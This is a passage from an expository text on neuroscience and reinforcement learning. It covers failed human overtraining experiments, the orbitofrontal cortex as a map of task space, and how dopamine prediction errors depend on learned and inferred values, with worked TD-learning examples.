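Extended training has rarely produced strong habits in human volunteers, which suggests that repetition alone does not build them. Until 2018, only one experiment had succeeded. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had people press keys for two snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for three days changed their key pressing less in response than those who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce the effect, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

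| What people worked for | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 16 blocks | 96 blocks |

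Longer training did not reliably increase habits in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants. People then cut their responses to the cue for that wrist by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the wrist that could still be shocked, and the extra training made no significant difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training length (p = 0.062), but the people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with an intermediate amount. For the coins and for the M&Ms and Fritos, the data were about four times as likely if longer training did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did.

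Small samples are unlikely to be the whole explanation. All five experiments had more participants than Tricomi's 31, three had more than twice as many, and the coin experiment compared long and short training within the same people. Thousands of key presses is also a fair amount of practice. But three days in a laboratory may not resemble years of taking the same route home, and telling volunteers that a coin is now worthless gives them a strong reason to think about the coin.

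The failures also affect how to interpret tests on patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder or addiction often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which researchers have taken as a sign of unusually strong habits. If the amount of practice barely affects results on these tests, the patients may instead have trouble using what they know about the outcome, as de Wit and colleagues suggest.

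Later work has not restored support for the simple overtraining effect. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried the other standard test, in which the outcome stays desirable but responding now prevents it. That test did not reveal habits in people either. Some apparent habits may be measurement errors. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if a procedure does not make people stop wanting the outcome, they will sensibly keep working for it, and the experimenter will mistake a goal-directed action for a habit.

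A habit could exist without showing in behavior, because a goal-directed decision overrides it before the person acts. van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, tested this by giving people something else to hold in mind during the task, which made their responses more habitual. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that researchers should study how habitual and goal-directed control combine instead of asking whether an action is wholly one or the other.

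The human results are therefore poor evidence that practice alone makes people indifferent to outcomes, but they don't rule out tendencies that appear when people's attention is elsewhere. In the shock experiment, people stopped pressing for the disconnected wrist without receiving any new reward or punishment. Learning that the electrodes there were disconnected was enough to change the action's value.

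## Values and goals inferred in frontal cortex

The volunteers who stopped pressing for the disconnected wrist were using an inferred value, which combines what an action leads to with what that outcome is worth now. *Preconditioned cues have no value* distinguishes an inferred value, which comes from something the cue leads to, from a cached value, which belongs to the cue itself.

Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, give a formula for a simple case, in which a rat has learned that a light comes before food:

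V(light) = p(food | light) × V(food)

The term p(food | light) is the rat's estimate of how likely food is after the light, which Wilson and colleagues set at 0.9. If the food is worth 1, the inferred value of the light is 0.9. If the food then makes the rat ill and its value drops to −1, the inferred value of the light becomes −0.9, although the rat has not seen the light since. Wilson and colleagues assume that behavior depends one-fifth on inferred value and four-fifths on cached value. With a cached value of 1 for the light, its combined value falls from 0.98 to 0.62. Real rats also respond less to the light after such an illness, but rats with a damaged orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) do not.

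Primary reward still matters here because the rat learned the food's value by eating it and falling ill. The rest of the calculation depends on the rat's world model, its knowledge of what leads to what. If the rat is wrong about what follows the light, it will misjudge the light's value even if it values the food correctly.

### A cue that never came before food

It is hard to prove that an animal has inferred a value, because most cues that predict food have also come before food and so could have a cached value. Sensory preconditioning avoids this problem. Experimenters first present hungry rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without food. They then present B followed by food and D followed by nothing. Finally, they present A and C without food. Normal rats look for food more during A than during C. Food never directly followed A, and B had no value yet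 when the rats learned that it followed A, so temporal-difference learning had no prediction error with which to raise A's value. The rats must have combined two separate facts, that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012), in *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, inactivated the OFC during the final test. The rats no longer responded more to A than to C, but they responded to B as usual. This helps to exclude the possibility that the rats had recalled A while learning that B brought food, and had attached a cached value to it then. Such a value should have survived inactivation at the test, as the value of B did. Costa and colleagues also found that rats with an inhibited OFC still responded more to B than to D, but about equally to A and C.

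The OFC also helps the rats learn the neutral pairs to begin with. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference in a sensory preconditioning task* (Sadacca, Wied and colleagues, 2018) reports that OFC neurons began to reflect the pairs before any food had appeared. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex during cue-cue learning*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) inhibited the OFC during that first stage, and the later response to A disappeared. They also found that the response to A depended on whether the rats still wanted the food, as it should if the value of A is inferred.

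*Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning* reports that sensory preconditioning also fails when experimenters disable the perirhinal or retrosplenial cortex, two areas that interact with the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, a brain-imaging study of people, both the hippocampus and the OFC came to represent the neutral pairs, but only the OFC carried information about the expected outcome when the cue that had preceded the reward appeared.

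### Value, map or teacher

Researchers disagree about what the OFC contributes to these inferences. The oldest of the main accounts holds that its neurons represent the value of the goods on offer, so that an animal can compare them. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad gave this account strong support in 2006 with recordings from monkeys that chose between juices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of OFC cells found in such experiments. Some cells' firing varies with the value of one particular juice on offer, some with which juice the monkey chooses, and the rest with the value of the chosen juice. OFC activity also depends on the animal's current appetite. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* cites recordings in which OFC neurons signaled the juice reward linked to an odor less strongly once the animal had drunk its fill of that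 juice.

Inactivating part of the OFC disrupts choice in mice, as expected if the OFC supplies the values for a choice. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, did this in mice that chose between different juices in varying amounts. The mice's choices became more variable, and the relative value of the two juices changed erratically.

Wilson and colleagues think that the OFC instead represents where the animal is in a map of the task. Such a map matters most when two situations look identical but require different actions. In an older experiment they discuss, monkeys had to alternate between two options, with a five-second delay between choices. Healthy monkeys reached about 90 percent correct, while monkeys with OFC damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials. Monkeys with such damage could learn to alternate when there was no delay.

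We would expect this pattern from an animal that can learn values but has lost part of its map of the task. A monkey that remembers its last choice can learn a separate set of values for each situation. After it chooses left, the right option is worth 1 and the left 0, and after it chooses right, the values are reversed. Without that memory, the two situations merge into one in which each option is rewarded about half the time, and no amount of reward will teach the monkey to alternate.

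Recordings also favor the view that the OFC holds a map of the task. When the identity of an odor predicted reward, about 77 percent of OFC neurons distinguished between odors. In another task with the same apparatus, reward depended on whether an odor matched the previous one. Only 15 percent of neurons distinguished between odors in that task, while 63 percent distinguished matches from nonmatches. *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making* similarly reports that the inner part of the OFC in people encoded details of the present and previous trials that mattered for the task, but not irrelevant ones.

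Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, propose that OFC neurons carry values but that the brain uses them mainly for learning. Most tasks cannot test this, because the animal chooses between the same things whose values it is learning. Miller and colleagues used a two-step task in which a rat chose between two ports and was then led to one of two other ports, where it might get a reward. The rat had to learn the values of the reward ports but never chose between them. It chose between the first two ports by planning, computing the value of each from where it was likely to lead.

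Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) encoded the values of the reward ports far more strongly than the values of the ports the rats chose between. Silencing the OFC as a rat entered a reward port was enough to disrupt its later choices, and the errors suggested that the rat had learned poorly from the outcome rather than had trouble choosing.

The results of the juice and port tasks conflict less than the accounts of the OFC do. In the juice task, the amounts vary, so the animal has to compare a different pair of offers from trial to trial. In the port task, it always chooses between the same two ports. The OFC may matter for choice mainly when an animal has to evaluate its options afresh. Wilson and colleagues also cite evidence that the inner part of the OFC is more concerned with economic value and the outer part with computing values from a model of the task. The neutral-cue experiments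 are a problem for any account in which the OFC carries only values, since its neurons learned the pairs when neither cue was worth anything. The map account explains these experiments easily, and it allows value to be one of the things neurons record about a place on the map.

### Goals held in activity

An animal with a map still needs a goal to make one destination better than another, and the frontal cortex may hold goals as patterns of ongoing activity. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* describes a model in which the active goal has a value that spreads backward through the map to every place from which the animal can reach the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that each step away from the goal multiplies the value by 0.9. In a corridor of five places with the goal at the right end, the values from left to right are about 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the goal moves to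 the left end, the order reverses at once. The animal does not have to walk the corridor again, and no connection has to change.

On this view, once an animal has eaten its fill, getting food is no longer a goal, and everything that led to food immediately loses its value. When people solved spatial problems in a brain scanner, patterns of OFC activity matched the parts of the model that represent the goal and the values of places near it. This match doesn't show that the OFC computes values the way the model does.

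Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) can change within a single decision. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes recordings from monkeys that learned what reward each of several pictures signaled and then chose between two of them. While a monkey was deciding, its OFC activity alternated between representing the value of the picture it would choose and the value of the other one.

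### When reward acts as evidence

If frontal activity tracks the animal's place on a map, a reward could change behavior by revealing where the animal is, without strengthening the action that came before it. Similarly, someone who finds a café closed on a public holiday will go elsewhere that day but won't think less of the café.

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) tested whether dopamine causes the effect of reward on the next choice. Mice chose between a left and a right port. Each choice led to one of two reward ports, upper or lower, on 80 percent of trials and to the other on 20 percent. At any time, either the upper port gave water 80 percent of the time and the lower 20 percent, or the reverse, or both gave it half the time. These odds changed in blocks without warning. Nothing in the box showed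 which port was currently better, so the mice had to infer this hidden state from where they had recently found water.

Suppose that left usually leads to the upper port, that a mouse has no idea which port is better, and that it finds water at the upper one. Leaving out the blocks with equal odds, Bayes's rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief in light of evidence, yields the following numbers:

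| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the upper port is the better one | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of water at the upper port | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Chance of water at the lower port | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Value of choosing left | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Value of choosing right | 0.5 | 0.39 |

One reward at the upper port therefore lowers the value of the lower port, which the mouse did not visit. It also makes left the better choice, even if the mouse chose right and reached the upper port by an unlikely route. Accordingly, the mice were more likely to repeat their choice after a reward reached by the usual route, and more likely to switch after one reached by the unlikely route. They departed from Bayes's rule only when a reward was missing, which was as informative as a reward, but which port it occurred at made little difference to their next choice.

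Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to activate the dopamine neurons of seven mice on a quarter of trials, just as a sound signaled whether water was coming. The stimulation had no detectable effect on the next choice, though it should have changed that choice as water did if dopamine carries the effect of reward. The data were about 20 times as likely if the stimulation did nothing to the next choice as if it acted like a reward. In another seven mice, inhibiting the dopamine neurons at the same moment made no difference either.

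The light did affect behavior. The same stimulation just after the first choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice, and mice would poke their noses into a port to receive it. Even at the outcome, stimulation made them start the next trial sooner. In a simpler task, inhibition made mice less likely to repeat the action they had just taken.

To explain the result, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a two-part model. The part representing frontal cortex was a recurrent network, in which the neurons' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next, so traces of past events can persist. It learned to predict what the mouse would observe next. Predicting whether a port would give a reward required tracking where recent rewards had come from, and the network's activity came to follow the hidden state. The part representing the basal ganglia learned from reward prediction errors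 which action to take given that activity. After training, the researchers froze every connection in both parts. The model still changed its choices when the better port changed, because each reward altered the activity of the frontal network.

The model also accounts for the timing of the dopamine effects. A burst of dopamine strengthens the link between a situation and the action the animal has just taken in it. Just after the first choice, that action is going left or right. At the outcome, it is poking the only lit reward port, which the mouse has to do anyway, so strengthening that link does not favor either side on the next trial.

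The mice had trained for four to six weeks before these tests, so the result doesn't show that they could have learned the task without dopamine. In the model, the basal ganglia need prediction errors to learn the task. This is compatible with the experiment in which researchers used a laser to teach rats that a lamp predicted sugar water, because those rats were learning about an unfamiliar cue. The frontal network is the part of the model that most needs testing, since Blanco-Pozo and colleagues measured and manipulated dopamine but not frontal cortex.

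### Slow learning that produces fast learning

A network that can revise values through its activity alone must first acquire the right connections, which takes time. This process is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works this way. In their account, called meta-reinforcement learning, reward slowly adjusts the connections of a recurrent network over many similar tasks. The network can then handle a new task of the same kind without further changes to its connections. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes a formal link to Bayesian inference, in which training gives the network prior expectations about the tasks it will meet.

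Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, separated mice's slow learning of a task over weeks from their fast adjustment to recent rewards. The mice licked to the left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, they became better at following recent rewards. In five mice, the experimenters used light after every choice to block an enzyme that connections in the orbitofrontal cortex need in order to strengthen. Over 30 sessions, these mice were slower than controls to learn to use recent rewards. In a separate group that had already mastered the task, blocking the enzyme had no detectable effect, and the mice kept adjusting to each change of side.

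Trained mice did, however, need activity in the OFC itself. When the experimenters silenced it between one choice and the next, past rewards largely stopped influencing the next choice. The mice fell back on a preference for one side rather than choosing at random. This preference was unrelated to recent rewards and drifted slowly over days.

These experiments support the theory better than a simulation could, but they leave unclear where recent rewards are stored. Past rewards regained most of their influence on the trials after OFC activity returned. If that activity had been the only record of past rewards, silencing the OFC should have erased it. Other regions may therefore hold a copy, and Hattori and colleagues also point out that they did not block every form of change in the connections.

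The theories also differ over what shapes the connections. In the network that Hattori and colleagues compared with their mice, reward prediction errors shape them. In the model by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, frontal connections change to improve predictions of what comes next, and reward is just another event to predict. If the second model is more accurate, innate circuits have less direct control over what the frontal cortex learns, although they still train the basal ganglia that act on it.

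An inferred value can change because connections change or because activity changes while the connections stay the same. Which one happens may depend on the animal's history. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) trained mice to link odors with outcomes. Mice with stable pairings formed lasting values that required changes in the connections of the basolateral amygdala, a region below the cortex that also helps to assign value. Mice whose pairings kept reversing learned to infer the new values without such changes. They adapted faster but forgot sooner. The results show that animals can shift from revising values through changes in connections to revising them through activity alone when their surroundings keep changing. The recordings come from the amygdala, so they don't establish that frontal cortex makes the same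 transition.

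## How the dopamine error depends on learned values

In the dopamine error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), innate circuits supply only the reward, r. The V terms are the animal's learned values, so these values help produce the error that changes them.

Suppose a trial ends when a monkey gets one drop of juice worth 1. Nothing follows the juice, so V(next) is 0 and the error is 1 − V(now). The table shows how that drop affects four different expectations when the learning rate is 0.5.

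| Value just before the juice | Error as the juice arrives | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

The primary reward, juice, is the same in every row. A monkey that expected nothing gets a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to what it just did. A monkey that expected 1.5 gets a dip, which weakens them. Both changes move the learned value toward the correct value of 1, but only because the brain subtracts the same value that it is training. If it subtracted an expectation of 1.5 while training a value that was already correct at 1, the juice would lower that value to 0.75.

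### Where the expectation comes from

Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area receive part of the expectation from neighboring inhibitory cells, which release the transmitter GABA. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* describes recordings by Cohen and colleagues in which these inhibitory cells behaved as an expectation signal should. They fired throughout the delay between a cue and its outcome, and they fired more when the cue predicted a larger reward. Their activity did not depend on whether the reward then arrived.

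Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, tested how expectation reduces the response to reward. Subtracting an expectation worth 1 would turn responses of 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1 and 2, while division might turn them into 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Only subtraction makes a fully expected reward cancel out, as the formula for δ requires. Eshel and colleagues varied when mice expected a reward and found that dopamine neurons subtract. They then used light to excite or inhibit the neighboring GABA cells, and found that these cells supply part of the signal that dopamine neurons subtract.

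Stimulating the GABA cells on both sides of the brain made mice lick much less in anticipation of a reward that an odor predicted. This may be because the stimulation made their expectation artificially high, so that an ordinary reward was a disappointment, as in the bottom row of the table. The licking alone doesn't prove this, because the stimulation could also have made the mice less eager to lick at that moment.

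The GABA cells are one of many sources of input to dopamine neurons. In 2016, Tian and colleagues recorded from neurons in mice that connect directly to dopamine neurons. They found information about both actual and expected reward in several brain regions, and many single neurons carried a mixture of the two. Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida (2017), in *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error*, conclude that dopamine neurons calculate the error themselves instead of receiving it already calculated. Much of the input to that calculation already combines primary reward with learned expectation, so r does not arrive as a separate signal.

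Many theories make the ventral striatum a main source of the expectation, because its neurons respond to cues for reward and connect to the midbrain. Takahashi, Langdon and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Specificity of Reward Prediction Errors Signaled by Putative Dopamine Neurons*, tested this in rats that sniffed an odor and then went to one of two wells for sugar water. Between blocks of trials, the experimenters changed either how long the rat waited for a drop or how many drops it got. In seven rats, the experimenters had destroyed, on average, a little over half of the core of the ventral striatum. They damaged only the side they recorded from, so that the other side would keep the rats' behavior normal.

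In nine undamaged rats, dopamine neurons fired at an unexpected drop of reward and fired less when an expected drop failed to come, whether the experimenters had changed the timing or the number of drops. In rats with damage to the ventral striatum, the neurons still signaled errors about the number of drops but not about their timing. A computer model showed the same pattern when the researchers impaired only its ability to learn precise times. The ventral striatum therefore seems to supply the expected time of a reward, while other regions can supply the expected amount. However, the surviving part of the ventral striatum's core might have been enough to supply the amount.

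### What the orbitofrontal cortex adds

Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) also distorts the error, apparently because the brain loses part of its description of the situation. In 2011, experimenters damaged the OFC on one side in seven rats and recorded dopamine neurons during the same two-well task. In six rats without the damage, the neurons fired most at an unexpected reward just after the reward changed, and less as the rats got used to it. In the rats with OFC damage, the burst started weaker and barely faded. None of their neurons significantly reduced its firing when an expected reward did not come.

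The neurons' responses to the odors helped to explain this. Two of the odors signaled which well the rat had to use. In damaged rats, the neurons still fired more for the odor that signaled the better well, but the difference was smaller than in undamaged rats. After a third odor, the rat could choose either well. In undamaged rats, firing after this odor depended on which well the rat was about to choose, but in damaged rats it did not.

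The experimenters compared the recordings with four versions of temporal-difference (TD) learning. In one, the OFC supplied the values, and removing those values eliminated the difference between the two informative odors, although the damaged rats still showed it. In two others, damage removed only part of the value signal, either within each rat or in some rats but not others. Those versions wrongly kept the difference between good and bad free choices. In the version that fit best, damage left value learning intact but removed the information about which way the rat was about to go.

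A simplified example shows how this produces a weak burst that doesn't fade. Suppose the left well gives one drop and the right well two, and then the amounts swap. A rat that distinguishes the wells expects one drop on the left, so the first double drop there causes an error of +1, which shrinks to 0 as the rat learns. If the rat instead treats both wells as a single situation that gives 1.5 drops on average, a double drop causes an error of +0.5 both before and after the swap, for as long as the task lasts, even though primary reward and the learning rule work normally. Each single drop would also cause a lasting error of −0.5, but a dip that small is hard to detect in neurons that fire only a few times a second.

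The wells changed together, so a rat that found a change at one could infer a change at the other before trying it. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of inference on dopaminergic prediction errors depend on orbitofrontal processing*, reanalyzed earlier recordings to see whether dopamine neurons reflected this inference. They compared trials on which the rat could have inferred the change with trials on which the same change came without that clue.

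Undamaged rats responded faster when they could infer that a reward had improved. Their dopamine neurons reacted less when the new reward arrived, or when the old one did not come, and more to the odor that now signaled the better reward. Dopamine neurons in rats with OFC damage showed none of these effects. The study reanalyzed existing data, so it does not independently confirm the 2011 result, but it suggests that an inference can shrink an error before the animal has experienced the new reward at that well.

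Other findings support a role for the OFC in supplying predictions. Costa and colleagues found that inactivating the outer part of the OFC selectively changed the dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens that depended on inference. Stalnaker, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors* that OFC neurons carry the predictions and not the errors. The predictions can also include features of a reward other than its value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* that rats' dopamine neurons fired briefly both when a reward changed flavor and when it gained extra drops.

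### How one cue trains another

A learned value can produce a prediction error even without a reward. Second-order conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov described in dogs, relies on this. An animal first learns that a light comes before juice. The experimenter then plays a tone before the light and gives no juice. The animal begins to respond to the tone, although it has never been followed by juice.

Suppose the light has a value of 1 and the tone a value of 0, with γ at 1 and α at 0.5. When the light follows the tone, the error is:

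δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = +1

The tone's value rises to 0.5. When no juice follows the light, the error is:

δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

The light's value falls to 0.5. The tone has gained value on a trial that brought the animal nothing, because the value of the light did the work of a reward. (If the juice never returns, both values eventually fall.)

This bootstrapping also appears to happen over longer sequences. Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023), in *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of ten rats as they ran between three reward ports. Movable barriers in a triangular maze of 49 small spaces determined the routes. If rats learn the value of each place from the value of the next, the effect of a reward should spread backward along the route over several runs. Dopamine should then reflect older rewards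 when a rat is far from a port than when it is close.

Krausz and colleagues found that when a rat got one reward among several failures on the same path, a bump in dopamine seemed to appear farther from the port on each later run. Across all sequences of rewards and failures, older outcomes affected dopamine most at points farther from the port.

In sensory preconditioning, animals experience two neutral cues in sequence before any reward, so ordinary TD learning cannot give value to the first cue. Yet *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to the first cue after the second had come to predict reward.

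*Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) proposes a model in which the animal learns that two cues tend to occur together, and evidence about one then changes the estimated value of the other even when the other is absent. The rat therefore doesn't need to work out the value when it hears the cue. If the orbitofrontal part of the model stops working, the model reverts to ordinary temporal-difference learning and the effect disappears, as it did in rats. The competing explanation is that the rat infers the value on hearing the cue, and this value then reaches its dopamine neurons. Under both explanations, the dopamine response includes the value of a cue that never came before food.

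### When inferred values train cached ones

The rats in the maze also changed their expectations faster than bootstrapping allows. After a reward at one port, dopamine was higher throughout the next approach to that port, even where the rat took a different route. The rats had apparently used their knowledge of the maze to infer that other paths to the port were now worth more. A model that combined this inference with TD learning fitted the dopamine measurements better than a model of either process alone.

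Dopamine usually rose as a rat ran toward a port in this maze, a pattern called a ramp. Nine of the ten rats showed it, and the ramp was larger when the port was more likely to give a reward. Ramps are hard to explain with TD learning, because once the values along a familiar route are correct, each place predicts the next and the errors should be zero. Krausz and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the ramp represents value, meaning expected reward discounted by distance, and that only the brief responses at the ports are errors. They note that in their earlier work, dopamine release ramped up without dopamine cells firing more.

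Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that ramps are errors after all. In their model, values inferred from a world model help to train the cached values in the striatum:

δ = r + γV_NET(next) − V_TD(now)

V_NET(next) = kV_MB(next) + (1 − k)V_TD(next)

V_TD is the cached value and V_MB is the inferred value. The weight k, set to 0.5 in the simulations, determines how much the inferred value counts. The inferred value contributes to the target that the cached value moves toward, but not to the prediction that the brain subtracts from that target. This is because the error exists to correct the cached value, so it should measure how far that value is from the best available estimate.

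Suppose a rat knows the layout of the five-place corridor described earlier, where inferred values rise from about 0.66 at the start to 1 at the food, but its cached values are all still 0. With γ at 0.9, the errors ramp up as the rat moves from each place to the next, and are about 0.33, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. Each error raises the cached value of the place the rat has just left. Once the cached values match the inferred ones, the errors are zero and the ramp disappears.

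If the inferred values also entered the prediction, they would cancel out, and the errors along the corridor would be zero from the start even though every cached value was wrong. Priestley and Akam found that such a learner was slower than one with no inferred values, whereas their own version was faster than both.

The model reproduces several kinds of dopamine ramp. In an experiment by Guru and colleagues (2020), mice ran back and forth between two rewards on a straight track. Ramps appeared within a few runs, shrank over long training and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards. In the model, ramps appear quickly because inference is fast, and they fade because cached values slowly catch up. In the maze of Krausz and colleagues, one reward can change the ramp on a different route because it changes the inferred value of every place that leads to the port. The model also reproduces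 the jump in dopamine when experimenters suddenly move a mouse forward in a virtual corridor, and the hump that replaces the ramp when the corridor gradually darkens.

All of this comes from simulations. Priestley and Akam predict that silencing the connections from frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons will abolish ramps, which would be a much stronger test. The journal eLife published their paper together with three reviews, before any revision. The reviewers found the idea plausible, but they raised several objections:

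- Inferred values might explain most of the results without any help from cached ones, which leaves it unclear what the cached values are for.
- In most of the simulations the inferred values learn at least 50 times as fast as the cached ones. For the Krausz maze the ratio drops to 10, and the paper doesn't explain why.
- Ordinary TD learning with a suitable description of the corridor already accounts for the jumps in dopamine, so those results do not favor the new model.
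- Recent evidence suggests that the brain calculates changes in value by comparing a signal from the striatum with a delayed copy of itself. An inferred value that arrived from frontal cortex without a matching negative copy could push cached values too high.
- Ramps persist in some experiments and fade in others, and the model predicts that they should fade in a stable environment.

The last objection may have an answer, since the two kinds of value would remain different in an environment where rewards keep changing. The objection about the delayed copy is more serious because it concerns whether the error would still make cached values converge to the correct values.

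### Learning backward from reward

Some researchers think that dopamine doesn't signal a TD error. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed that it instead helps animals learn what causes a reward by looking back from the reward to what came before. TD learning estimates how likely a reward is after a cue. A backward-looking learner estimates how likely the cue is to have come before a reward, and compares this with how often the cue occurs anyway.

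The probability that juice follows a light can differ from the backward probability, which is the probability that the light came before a given drop of juice. Suppose a light comes on 100 times and a drop of juice follows it 50 times. The forward probability is 0.5, but the backward probability is 1 because the light came before every drop. If the experimenter adds 50 drops at other times, the forward probability stays at 0.5 and the backward probability falls to 0.5.

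In one experiment by Jeong and colleagues, mice received sugar water at unpredictable times, and their dopamine responses to it grew with experience. A prediction error should have started large and, if anything, shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar water in that place. TD learning could explain the growth with the extra assumption that the mice first had to learn that some sound or sensation at delivery meant sugar.

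Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which mice learned that an odor predicted water, then received extra water between trials. The extra water came without warning for some mice and after a second odor for others. In both groups, a smaller share of the rewards followed the original odor, so a backward-looking learner should have lowered its estimate for that odor. But dopamine responses to the original odor and anticipatory licking fell only in the mice that got the extra water without warning.

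The term V(now) explains the difference. Unannounced water makes the time between trials more valuable, so the odor is a smaller improvement. If a second odor announces the extra water, that odor acquires the value and the waiting time remains worth little. To get this result, Qian and colleagues had to give their TD model a suitable description of the time between trials. This is a weakness, because a theory is hard to refute if its description of the situation can be changed to fit the data. They partly met this concern by showing that recurrent networks trained with TD errors developed a similar representation on their own.

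This experiment favors TD learning, though TD learning doesn't explain the growing responses in Jeong's mice without further assumptions. Even if the backward-looking theory were right and reward started the search for a cause, the dopamine teaching signal would still depend on what the animal had learned about cues and rewards.

### How much of the error comes from reward

Even if learned inputs never alter r, a fixed reward signal determines very little of the error most of the time. Between rewards, r is 0, so the error is γV(next) − V(now).

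Reward does constrain the errors of a whole trial taken together. If γ is 1 and nothing of value follows the trial, adding up the errors gives:

sum of δ = total reward − V(start)

Every value in between cancels out because it is added when the animal enters a place and subtracted when it leaves. In the light-and-juice example that introduced TD learning, the errors added up to 1 on every trial, although they moved from the juice to the light as the monkey learned.

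The sum of the errors doesn't determine how much each step is strengthened. Suppose that every cached value in a corridor is 0 except for a mistaken value of 3 in the middle, and that food worth 1 waits at the end. The errors are +3 on entering the middle, −3 on leaving it and +1 at the food. They add up to 1, which matches the reward from the food. But dopamine strengthens the step into the middle three times as much as the step that reaches the food, and it weakens the step out of the middle. If the rat stops in the middle, it gets the +3 error without the −3 that would offset it.

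Inferred values loosen even this constraint. In the model by Priestley and Akam, V_NET counts positively when the rat enters a place and V_TD counts negatively when it leaves, so the two cancel only when inferred and cached values agree. The errors in the corridor with no cached values add up to about 1.5 before the rat reaches food worth 1.

Some dopamine signals may not contain primary reward. The action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the striatum depends on the animal's actions, not the rewards it receives. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) try to explain this signal within a theory of reward. They propose that dopamine serves to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from a default behavior. If the default follows the animal's own recent choices, as in one version of their theory, the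 penalty is also learned.

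## What a fixed reward signal can correct

Under certain conditions, temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects every learned value, however wrong the values were at the start. It does so even though the values train one another between rewards, and it can do so even if no reward ever arrives.

### A false value in a world without reward

Suppose that place A always leads to place B, that B leads to nothing, and that neither ever brings a reward. The true value of both is 0, but a rat starts out with V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the rat updates A as it moves on to B, and then updates B as the trial ends:

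V(A) ← V(A) + 0.1 × (0.9 × V(B) − V(A))

V(B) ← V(B) + 0.1 × (0 − V(B))

After n trials, V(B) = 0.9ⁿ and V(A) = 0.1n × 0.9ⁿ.

| Trials completed | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The mistake spreads to A before it fades. From trial 11 onward, the rat overvalues A more than B, where the mistake began. If another place led to A, that place's value would peak later and lower, at about 0.23 after trials 19 and 20. Although the error is temporary, a rat offered a choice between A and a place correctly valued at 0.2 would prefer A at any point from trial 3 to trial 23.

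The correction comes from the end of the trial. Nothing follows B, so the target for V(B) is 0 and doesn't depend on any estimate. If an experimenter lifted the rat out each time it reached B, before it could learn that nothing came next, V(B) would stay at 1 and V(A) would climb toward 0.9, even though the rat gets no reward whether or not it is lifted out.

### The conditions for full correction

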